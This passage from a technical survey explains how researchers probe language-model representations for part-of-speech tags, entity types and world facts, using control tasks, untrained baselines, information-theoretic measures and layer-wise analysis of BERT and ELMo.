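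A few hundred sentences are not enough for this, because few combinations of words repeat. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder falls 7 points below the baseline, while the trained model loses only about 2 points of its own accuracy. The untrained encoder's word vectors, which contain no information about neighbouring words, scored about 79%, higher than its first recurrent layer. With so few examples, adding information about the neighbours lowered accuracy.

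Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to name a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. The probes did better with the untrained encoder than with any trained one. The trained models therefore give a probe less information about exactly which words are nearby, so their advantage on tags must come from keeping something more useful for tagging. The experiment doesn't show how much of the trained model's 96.9% still depends on memorised combinations.

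The amount of data used to train the probe can reverse a ranking of encoders. The untrained encoder did better than every encoder trained to copy its input when the probe was trained on all the tagged sentences, but worse than all of them when the probe was trained on only 1% of those sentences.

### How far the nearest words go

Tenney and colleagues ran a similar test on ELMo. They kept its trained word layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which rotate vectors without stretching them. This randomized ELMo clearly beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights still accounted for over 70% of the full ELMo's gain over that baseline across the edge-probing tasks. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the learned weights accounted for only about half of the gain on POS tags when the probe had all the data. Random mixing may work well for POS tagging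 in particular.

Another baseline had no pretrained context at all. Tenney and colleagues took ELMo's context-free word vectors and added a convolutional layer, a small trainable component that combines each word's vector with those of its immediate neighbours. A window of one word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, averaged over tasks, and two words on each side closed 79%. For POS tags and other syntactic labels, they put the share captured by the wider window at 80 to 90%. (This has to be a share of the gain, since the lexical baseline alone already reaches 93% of ELMo's raw POS score.)

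The 70% and the 72% are compatible because they overlap. The convolutional layer learns its weights from the labelled examples, so its success means that the nearest words contain most of the necessary information and that supervised training can extract it. ELMo's pretraining extracts much of the same information without labels. This is expected for POS tags, because a preceding *the* or *will* nearly determines the tag of *back*. A gain over the lexical baseline on POS tags is therefore good evidence that a word's vector reflects the neighbouring words, but weak evidence that the model has analysed the whole sentence.

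Longer-range information is easier to detect on other tasks. When Tenney and colleagues probed for dependency labels, the scores of the convolutional and scrambled models fell quickly as the distance between the two linked words grew. Full ELMo's score dropped only 7 points when the words were eight tokens further apart than adjacent words.

Distant words can help identify what a name refers to just by appearing in the sentence, whatever the grammar. If *Senator* appears anywhere in a sentence, *Washington* is more likely to be a person or a government and less likely to be a football team. Tenney and colleagues tested this by adding a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their order, to the lexical baseline. On entity types, it captured 20 to 50% of the gain from the full model, depending on the model. For a model like ELMo, which gains about 3.5 points on entity types,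 that is 0.7 to 1.8 points. The bag of words captured much less on most other tasks, but it captured over 70% of ELMo's gain on relations between two things, where a word like *caused* often indicates the relation.

### A control task in miniature

Unlike these baselines, which all change the probe's input, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the same vectors but make the labels meaningless, to measure how much a probe can memorise. For example, suppose the vocabulary has four words, *the*, *guards*, *watch* and *back*, there are three tags, and the two test sentences are *the guards watch the back* and *the watch guards the back*.

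1. Draw a random tag for each word type. Suppose the draw gives NOUN to *the*, DET to *guards*, NOUN to *watch* and VERB to *back*.
2. Relabel the training and test sentences, giving every token the tag drawn for its word type.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors, with the new labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

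| | the | guards | watch | the | back | the | watch | guards | the | back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | DET | NOUN | VERB | DET | NOUN | DET | NOUN | VERB | DET | NOUN |
| Control tag | NOUN | DET | NOUN | NOUN | VERB | NOUN | NOUN | DET | NOUN | VERB |

In the real task, *guards* and *watch* swap tags between the two sentences, so the probe needs context. In the control task, each word has the same arbitrary tag in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict that tag, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorize the tag.

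Suppose a linear probe gets nine of the ten real tags right and six of the ten control tags (those for *the* and *back*). Its selectivity is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. If a bigger probe also gets nine real tags right but memorises all ten control tags, its selectivity is 90 − 100 = −10 points.

For the Penn Treebank, Hewitt and Liang drew the control tags from the 45 real tags in proportion to how often each one occurs. Even a probe that memorises perfectly can't reach 100% accuracy on these control tags, because the test sentences contain words that were not in the training data, and the probe can only guess their tags.

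### What the controls showed about probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang first compared probes of different sizes on ELMo's first recurrent layer. The last two rows of the table are for probes they deliberately restricted. The linear one compresses its input to 10 numbers before computing the 45 tag scores, and the other has only 10 hidden units.

| Probe | POS | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
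| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to ten numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so nearly all of the extra capacity is useless for POS tagging. The two restricted probes lose almost nothing on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not make them more selective. A typical setting lowered the larger probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on fewer sentences did increase selectivity for POS tags, which fits Zhang and Bowman's results.

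The larger probe's low selectivity, 4.5 points, means that it could store an arbitrary tag for almost every word it had met, which makes its score of 97.3 less informative about how the vectors are organised. It doesn't mean that only 4.5 of the 97.3 points are genuine. A tagger that memorises one tag per word gets about 92% of English tags right, so a probe at 97.3 must be using context for at least some of the rest. Control tasks of this kind also can't detect the memorising that Zhang and Bowman found in the untrained encoder, because a control tag depends on one word alone and so doesn't test whether a probe has memorised combinations of neighbouring words.

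The probes also made different mistakes. The one with the large hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in *rental equipment*, but it often labelled singular names ending in *-s* as plural, such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* Hewitt and Liang guess that it combined separate signs in the vector that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun. If so, the probe added a distinction that wasn't already in the vectors.

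They next kept the linear probe fixed and changed the vectors. The control scores here follow from the accuracies and selectivities that they report.

| Vectors | POS | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer is worse than the first and hardly better than random weights. With the larger probe, it scores slightly below random weights (97.0 against 97.1). These results could suggest that the second layer has lost part-of-speech information or never represented it.

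The control scores suggest another explanation. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify the word from it more easily, and knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its tag. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, but the probe still gets 96.6% of the tags right, probably by relying more on something like grammatical category itself. The 0.6-point difference in accuracy is therefore a poor reason to prefer the first layer, though this doesn't prove that the second represents parts of speech better.

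### The objection from prompting

The layer comparison depends on control scores changing with the vectors. Hewitt and Liang also state that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where the difference between the two claims matters.

"Probing via Prompting" probed GPT-2 without adding a classifier. Each input consisted of the sentence, a separator, the word or name to label and an end marker, and GPT-2 had to predict a special label token next. A prompt of 200 trainable vectors came before each input, and training changed only these vectors. The paper compared this method with ordinary probes on the small GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

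| Method | POS, pretrained | POS, random weights | Control, pretrained | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

The two checks lead to different conclusions about the prompt. With random weights, it scores barely above the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag, and on entity types it exactly matches the score from always choosing the most common type. It therefore seems to learn very little on its own. But with the pretrained model, it scores highest of the three methods on the control task, which gives it the lowest selectivity, at 19.80 compared with 24.43 and 40.81 for the two probes.

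Li and colleagues blame the control task. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should be the same on any vectors, but it falls sharply for all three methods when the model's weights are random. They are right that a control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. A pretrained model can't contain labels drawn at random afterwards, but it can make words easier to identify, and identifying the word is half of the task.

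That doesn't rule out the prompt learning the task itself, though. All three methods used the same pretrained model, and the prompt still learned arbitrary tags for about three quarters of the tokens. It may also fail on random weights because it has to steer the layers that process it, which may be impossible when those layers do nothing coherent. An ordinary probe only reads vectors. Li and colleagues suggest much the same and concede that a trained prompt might learn the task by itself. The prompt's 94.28% on real tags deserves the same caution as the 94.01% from the probe with hidden layers.

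Their results also give reason not to compare controls across studies. A probe with hidden layers got 47.89% of POS tags right on the random GPT-2, while Zhang and Bowman's got 93.7% on their untrained encoder. Selectivity also varies widely, from 4.5 for the large probe on ELMo to 24.43 for a roughly similar one on GPT-2. The studies differ in architecture and training, with Li and colleagues training for a single pass over the data. Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes on the same vectors, ideally alongside results from an untrained model.

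### Labels that hardly depend on context

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They probed for inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for the lexeme, the dictionary word behind a form (*walk* for *walked*). Linear probes were again more selective than probes with a hidden layer. Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, even in early layers, where probes identified the lexeme with 80 to 100% accuracy.

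Li and Subramani take the near-zero figure to mean that surface correlations explain most of that accuracy. But *walked* belongs to the lexeme *walk* in nearly every sentence, so the lexeme task, like its control, mostly requires remembering one label per word. Its selectivity would be low even if the vectors identified every word perfectly. The effect is less extreme for POS tags, but most English word types take only one tag, so selectivity will tend to understate what the vectors encode about POS tags too.

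Another way to rule out memorised words is to use different word types in the training and test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of characters in a word, does this and argues that control tasks are then unnecessary. The argument works for that task, but for POS tags, such a split would confine words like *the* and *of* to either the training or the test data, and a probe could still use familiar endings such as *-ly* to tag unfamiliar words.

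Multi-word names raise a different problem, which led Aduah and Meyer to use models with random weights as their baseline for NER. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring entity tags word by word and assigning each word type a random tag. This makes it possible to measure selectivity for entity types, but it no longer tests whether a probe gets the whole name right.

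### Facts about places and people in static word vectors

Control experiments matter beyond part-of-speech and named-entity tagging, because researchers also use probes to argue that language models represent the world. In a prominent 2024 example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes on Llama-2 models can predict where a place is and when a historical figure died. They described such representations of place and time as basic ingredients of a world model.

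Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on their data with static word vectors, which, like GloVe's, don't change with context. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. A further comparison used Wikipedia2Vec, which also has one static vector for each Wikipedia article and so distinguishes between places or people with the same name. The language models processed each name without a surrounding sentence.

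The table covers only places and people with an article vector. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for. Perfect predictions would give an R² of 1, and predicting the average every time would give about 0.

| Vectors | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
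| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Simple averages of word vectors account for about half or more of the variation, even though no network has processed the names. The vectors record which words tend to occur near each other, and these patterns contain a lot of information about geography. For instance, names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as *organising*, while names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities and cities.

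Llama-2's typical error on places is a third of the article vectors'. But much of its advantage over static vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of the places in the correct country is enough to get an R² of 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors and 0.07 for GloVe. And when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, every kind of vector did worse than always guessing the average of the missing coordinates, which a real map ought to beat.

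The article vectors have an unfair advantage. They start with the correct identity of each place or person, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, the source of the data. Barenholtz concludes that decoding a fact from a language model's vectors is not enough to show that the model has an internal map, but does not rule one out. Barenholtz proposes reporting every decoding result next to the result from static vectors, and stating both the kind and the size of the model's advantage.

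Studies of tags have mostly done this already, with their lexical baselines. Their results are also better evidence than the geographical ones that the vectors contain information about context. A static vector could in principle hold a city's location, which is the same in every sentence, but not the tag of *back*, which varies. When a probe tags both *the back* and *will back* correctly, the vectors must contain something about the context, even if only the identity of the previous word. Entity types are closer to the geographical case, because most names keep the same type wherever they occur. Only names like *Washington*, whose type varies, are useful for testing what the context adds.

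## What information theory says a probe score measures

Control experiments show that a probe's score depends on both what the vectors contain and what the probe learns. In 2020 several researchers tried to define exactly what the vectors contain, using information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another.

### Entropy, mutual information and a probe's loss

The entropy of a tag is our uncertainty about it before we see anything. Eight equally likely tags have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. If some tags are more common than others, guessing is easier and the entropy is lower. For a tag $Z$ that takes each value $z$ with probability $p(z)$,

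$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Mutual information is the average drop in this uncertainty once we know something else, such as the model's representation $R$ of the word:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the tag that remains after making the best possible use of the vector. We can't calculate it directly without knowing the true probability of every tag for every vector. We can estimate it with a probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gives to the correct tag. The toy probe that gave 0.82 to VERB in one sentence and 0.95 to NOUN in another has losses of 0.29 and 0.07 bits, which average 0.18 bits.

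Cross-entropy equals $H(Z \mid R)$ plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

$$I(Z;R) \geq H(Z) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

If the tags have an entropy of 3.0 bits and the probe's loss on new text is 0.2 bits, the vectors contain at least 2.8 bits of information about the tag. A worse probe, with a loss of 0.5 bits, would show only that the same vectors contain at least 2.5 bits.

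In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound on the information the vectors contain about the tags. This contradicts the usual advice to prefer simple probes. They also reject the distinction between a representation encoding the tags and a probe learning the task, since learning to predict tags from the vectors is how one measures that information.

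Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by rearranging the same equation:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(Z) - I(Z;R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

If one model's vectors give a loss of 0.2 bits and another's give 0.3, the second model's vectors may contain less information about tags, or the probe may have fitted them less well. The objection therefore holds for comparisons between models, but it doesn't weaken the bound. A loss of 0.2 bits guarantees at least 2.8 bits of information about tags, whatever the size of the probe.

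### Why a representation can't add information

A model computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else. Anyone who has the sentence could run the model and get the same vectors, so the vectors can't reveal anything about the tags that the sentence doesn't. This is the data-processing inequality:

$$I(Z;R) \leq I(Z;S)$$

Now suppose that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors. In principle, one can then work out the sentence from its vectors, so the same argument applies in reverse and gives $I(Z;S) \leq I(Z;R)$. The two quantities must therefore be equal, which means that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text does.

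So would the vectors of an untrained network that kept sentences distinct. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give a more extreme example, in which each sentence is replaced by its own arbitrary integer. The integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, though no practical tagger could use it. If "encodes" means mutual information, then, nearly everything encodes parts of speech and pretraining gets no credit. (The inequality also covers tags that a separate program predicts from the sentence, although they may still help a system in practice.)

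Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. With perfect probes, the advantage of contextual vectors over word-only vectors would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the tag. That amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every model that gives different sentences different vectors.

The argument assumes that different texts never get the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues thought this safe because, ignoring rounding, there are far more possible vectors than sentences. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved that in left-to-right Transformers with randomly drawn starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different texts get the same final vector is zero. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts on each of several real models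 and found no identical vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that this kind of invertibility holds only for vectors that come from actual text, since the operations inside a Transformer are not invertible for arbitrary inputs.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the text in practice. Their method works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the model reproduces the stored vector. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token texts from GPT-2's vectors, in 28 seconds on average. They infer that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. In a left-to-right model, however, the information is missing when the words that determine the tag come after the word being tagged.

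### Estimates for eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated these quantities for universal POS tags with multilingual BERT. They compared BERT with two kinds of context-free vector: fastText vectors, which use a word's spelling, and "one-hot" vectors, which only identify the word. For each, they tried 50 probes and kept the best. The table shows results for five of the languages, in bits.

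| Language | Training words | Tag entropy | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Loss with one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the tag entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that POS tagging is not a very informative probing task, because the word alone determines most tags. As with the accuracy gains, BERT's advantage is a larger share of the uncertainty that remains once the word is known. In English, its 0.16-bit advantage is 41% of the 0.39 bits that remain with fastText, and in Korean the figure is 45%.

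The Turkish and Tamil results can't be true differences in mutual information, because BERT's vectors identify the word and so must contain at least as much information as fastText's. The probes had too little data to extract it. Both kinds of vector in the context-free columns also identify the word, so in theory they are equally informative, yet their English losses are 0.39 and 0.64 bits. Although meant to estimate mutual information, these experiments mostly measured how easily a probe could learn the tags from a limited treebank.

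Zhu and Rudzicz argue that this comparison with context-free vectors is nearly equivalent to a control task. Their derivation assumes that the random control tags are independent of the representation. That assumption doesn't hold for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because each word keeps the same random tag, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the tag. Their experimental evidence isn't strong either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16 in English, French and Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

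### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract, but said that almost nobody had defined "easier". They named one possible exception, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). That paper gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

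Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Z)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R)$$

The first expression is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can approach. The second, called "$\mathcal{V}$-information", is how much the vector lowers that loss compared with predicting without it. If the family contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information.

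In the earlier example, no straight line separates the nouns, with vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the verbs, with vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All four vectors are equally common. The vector determines the tag, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than give each tag a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers in each vector together, the result is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. A linear probe can now extract the full bit, although the mutual information has stayed the same.

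Under this definition the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so it makes sense to credit a model with making tags easier to read. The quantity is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family isn't too complex, the estimation error shrinks with more data, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the theory to probing, arguing that the goal was never to measure mutual information. They treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the information. They also changed the comparison with the lexical baseline. Researchers normally subtract the baseline's score from the score on the contextual vectors, which penalises a layer for losing information about the word itself. In conditional probing, the probe on the contextual vector also receives the word vector, so the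 contextual vector only has to supply what the word vector lacks.

Conditional probing addresses a question left open by Hewitt and Liang, who suspected that ELMo's second layer looked worse than the first for POS tags only because the word was harder to identify there. With linear probes and fine-grained tags, subtracting the word vector's score from each layer's score gives the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gives 0.21 and 0.20. The gap shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01, so most of it came from word identity, as they had suspected. For named entities, the gap was only 0.01 bits by either method.

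The result still depends on the family of probes, and it isn't obvious which one to choose. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose copying the structure of the part of the model that receives the vectors, which makes the choice less arbitrary. To measure how much syntax an attention head could extract, they use a probe built exactly like one. They find that it can recover most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT and two related models, but say it remains open whether the models use this information.

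### Description length

$\mathcal{V}$-information is defined by the best probe in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes this effort in the score. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the tags, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a tag that the probe predicts with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe, so the message length must also account for learning one.

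In their "online code", Alice sends the tags in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per tag for $K$ possible tags. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next one more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. If the blocks end at positions $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} L_b, \qquad L_b = \sum_{j=t_{b-1}+1}^{t_b} -\log_2 q_b(z_j \mid r_j)$$

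where $L_b$ is the cost of block $b$, $z_j$ is the tag of word $j$, $r_j$ is its vector, and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $b$.

This invented example compares two models, A and B, on 1,000 words with eight possible tags, so encoding each tag takes 3 bits without a probe.

| Tags sent | Probe trained on | A, bits per tag | A, total | B, bits per tag | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
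| 1–100 | nothing | 3.0 | 300 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 101–200 | 100 tags | 1.0 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 201–400 | 200 tags | 0.6 | 120 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 tags | 0.3 | 180 | 0.3 | 180 |
| All | | | 700 | | 1,030 |

By the last block the probes are equally good, so an ordinary test at that point would show no difference. Model B has the longer code because its probe needed more examples to reach that level. Without any probe the message would take 3,000 bits, so A compresses it by a factor of 4.3 and B by a factor of 2.9.

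Voita and Titov used this code on ELMo with both the Penn Treebank's 45 tags and the random tags of a control task. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design that earlier work had found unselective. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | POS accuracy | Control accuracy | POS code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
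| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the first layer, the real tags took about 0.1 bits each to encode and the random ones more than 0.5, though the accuracies differed by under 6 points. A second method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar code lengths. It also removed unneeded units during training, shrinking the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

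On the word vectors, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. This correctly reflects that a word vector determines every random tag but only some of the real ones, although Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong here. The code for random tags is longer because the probe must learn thousands of unrelated facts.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy ranked ELMo's first layer above the second with one random seed and below it with another, while description length always ranked the first layer higher. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

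Code length separates a trained model from an untrained one less sharply. Voita and Titov repeated some of the edge-probing tasks with a copy of ELMo that had random weights above its word vectors. Encoding the POS labels took 462 thousand bits with the word vectors, 294 thousand with the random first layer and 192 thousand with the trained one. The random layer therefore saved 62% as many bits as the trained one, not much less than its 68% share of the gain in accuracy. Voita and Titov conclude that the random model benefits from context less than half as much, which is true of compression ratios but not of bits saved. For entity types the code lengths were 40, 35 and 27 thousand bits, so the random layer saved only 38% as many bits as the trained one, and pretraining contributed more to reading entity types than to reading parts of speech.

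### What still depends on the probe and the data

Measuring description length still requires choosing a probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, because Alice and Bob must agree on its design and training method. The result also depends on dataset size. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, note that the code length grows without limit as the dataset grows. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uncompressed length by the code length, which makes results from different datasets easier to compare. Dataset size still has some effect on this ratio, because the early blocks, which take more bits per tag to encode, make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

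Pimentel and Cotterell revised the earlier mutual-information argument by asking how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. They plot this quantity, Bayesian mutual information, as a curve that starts at zero. With unlimited data, it approaches the true mutual information if the probe's family contains the true distribution, and the $\mathcal{V}$-information if it doesn't. On English POS tags, random word vectors start far below fastText and slowly catch up, as expected if both identify the word. With very few examples the curve can fall below zero, because the probe overfits and predicts worse than it would have without the vectors. The full curve is more informative than any single point, but it still applies to only one probe family and one treebank.

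*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and estimates it roughly by the area under the learner's loss curve above its final loss. Voita and Titov use nearly the same quantity to measure how much a probe has to learn. Finzi and colleagues look for a large area because they want training data with a lot to learn from, but a small area is the better result for a probe because it means that the model already represents the labels in a form the probe can learn easily.

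Another approach tests whether the probe alone could produce a high score. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives an upper limit on a probe's training accuracy when the probe's weights hold a fixed number of bits and the model has no information about the labels. With enough balanced yes-or-no labels, that limit falls to chance. For POS tags, though, "no information" is too easy to reject, because even an untrained model's vectors identify the word and so carry information about its tag.

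Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting a score relative to a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple inputs predict the property, and the ceiling is how well everything available to the model predicts it:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small Transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, where both limits can be calculated exactly. When the data changed, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the property, not because the representation had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the range between them rose from 78% to 82%.

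The same calculation changes the comparison between POS tags and names in Liu and colleagues' results, with GloVe's scores as the floor and those of the best earlier systems as the ceiling. BERT-large scored 96.7 on POS tags and 84.4 on named-entity recognition, which is 83% and 82% of the way from floor to ceiling. The named-entity share drops to 75% if the ceiling is the 94.6 that a fine-tuned system later reached on the same news stories. GPT's shares are only 44% and 13%, but these ceilings are too high for it, because they come from systems that could use the words on both sides of the target word, not only those before it.

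## Layers, training stages and features that carry tag information

Most of the scores so far come from a model's best layer or from a mixture of all its layers. Researchers have also studied at which layer the tags become readable, how much training this takes, and which components of a vector carry the information. Older language software tagged the words first, then parsed the sentence, then dealt with names and meaning. In 2019, BERT appeared to have learned much the same order without being designed to.

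### Mixing weights and cumulative scoring

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made this claim in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They ran the eight edge-probing tasks on frozen BERT models and measured in two ways which layers each task depends on.

The first measure comes from the way an edge probe mixes the layers. For each token $i$, the probe receives

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

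Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$, and layer 0 holds the context-free subword vectors. The mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to one, and $\gamma$ scales the whole sum. The probe learns these numbers along with its other weights, separately for each task. A large weight suggests that a layer is useful for the task. The average layer, weighted in this way, is the centre of gravity:

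$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$$

The second measure, cumulative scoring, needs a series of probes. The first can use only layer 0, the next can use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is the difference between two neighbouring probes, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

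For an invented model with three layers above its word vectors, the results for POS tags might look like this:

| Layer | Mixing weight | F1 using this layer and all below | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 88 | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 94 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 96 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 97 | 1 |

The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8. The expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 9, or about 1.4. Layer 1 is enough to correct most of the words that the word vectors get wrong, but a probe with access to every layer gives the most weight to layer 2, which may hold the same information in a form that is easier to use. The expected layer ignores the 88 points from layer 0 because it describes only what the contextual layers add.

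### The order of tasks in BERT

In the 24-layer BERT-large, POS tags came first by both measures, followed by phrase types, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. In the 12-layer BERT-base, the tasks came in generally the same order and at roughly the same relative depths. As in the invented example, the two measures give different layers. Most of the gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights are in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that a probe can predict many labels from shallow clues in the early layers and needs the later layers only for harder cases.

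POS tags are an extreme case of this. At layer 0, 89% of them were already correct, so the finding that BERT processes parts of speech first is based on the roughly 8% of words that are tagged correctly only with context.

Entity types fit less neatly into the sequence. The paper's abstract places them after parsing and before semantic roles, but their expected layer is low because the probe types many names correctly as soon as it can use layer 1. Results for the remaining names keep improving into the high layers, although the mixing weights are only weakly concentrated there. Tenney and colleagues suggest that these late gains may come from fine distinctions, such as that between an organisation and a geo-political entity.

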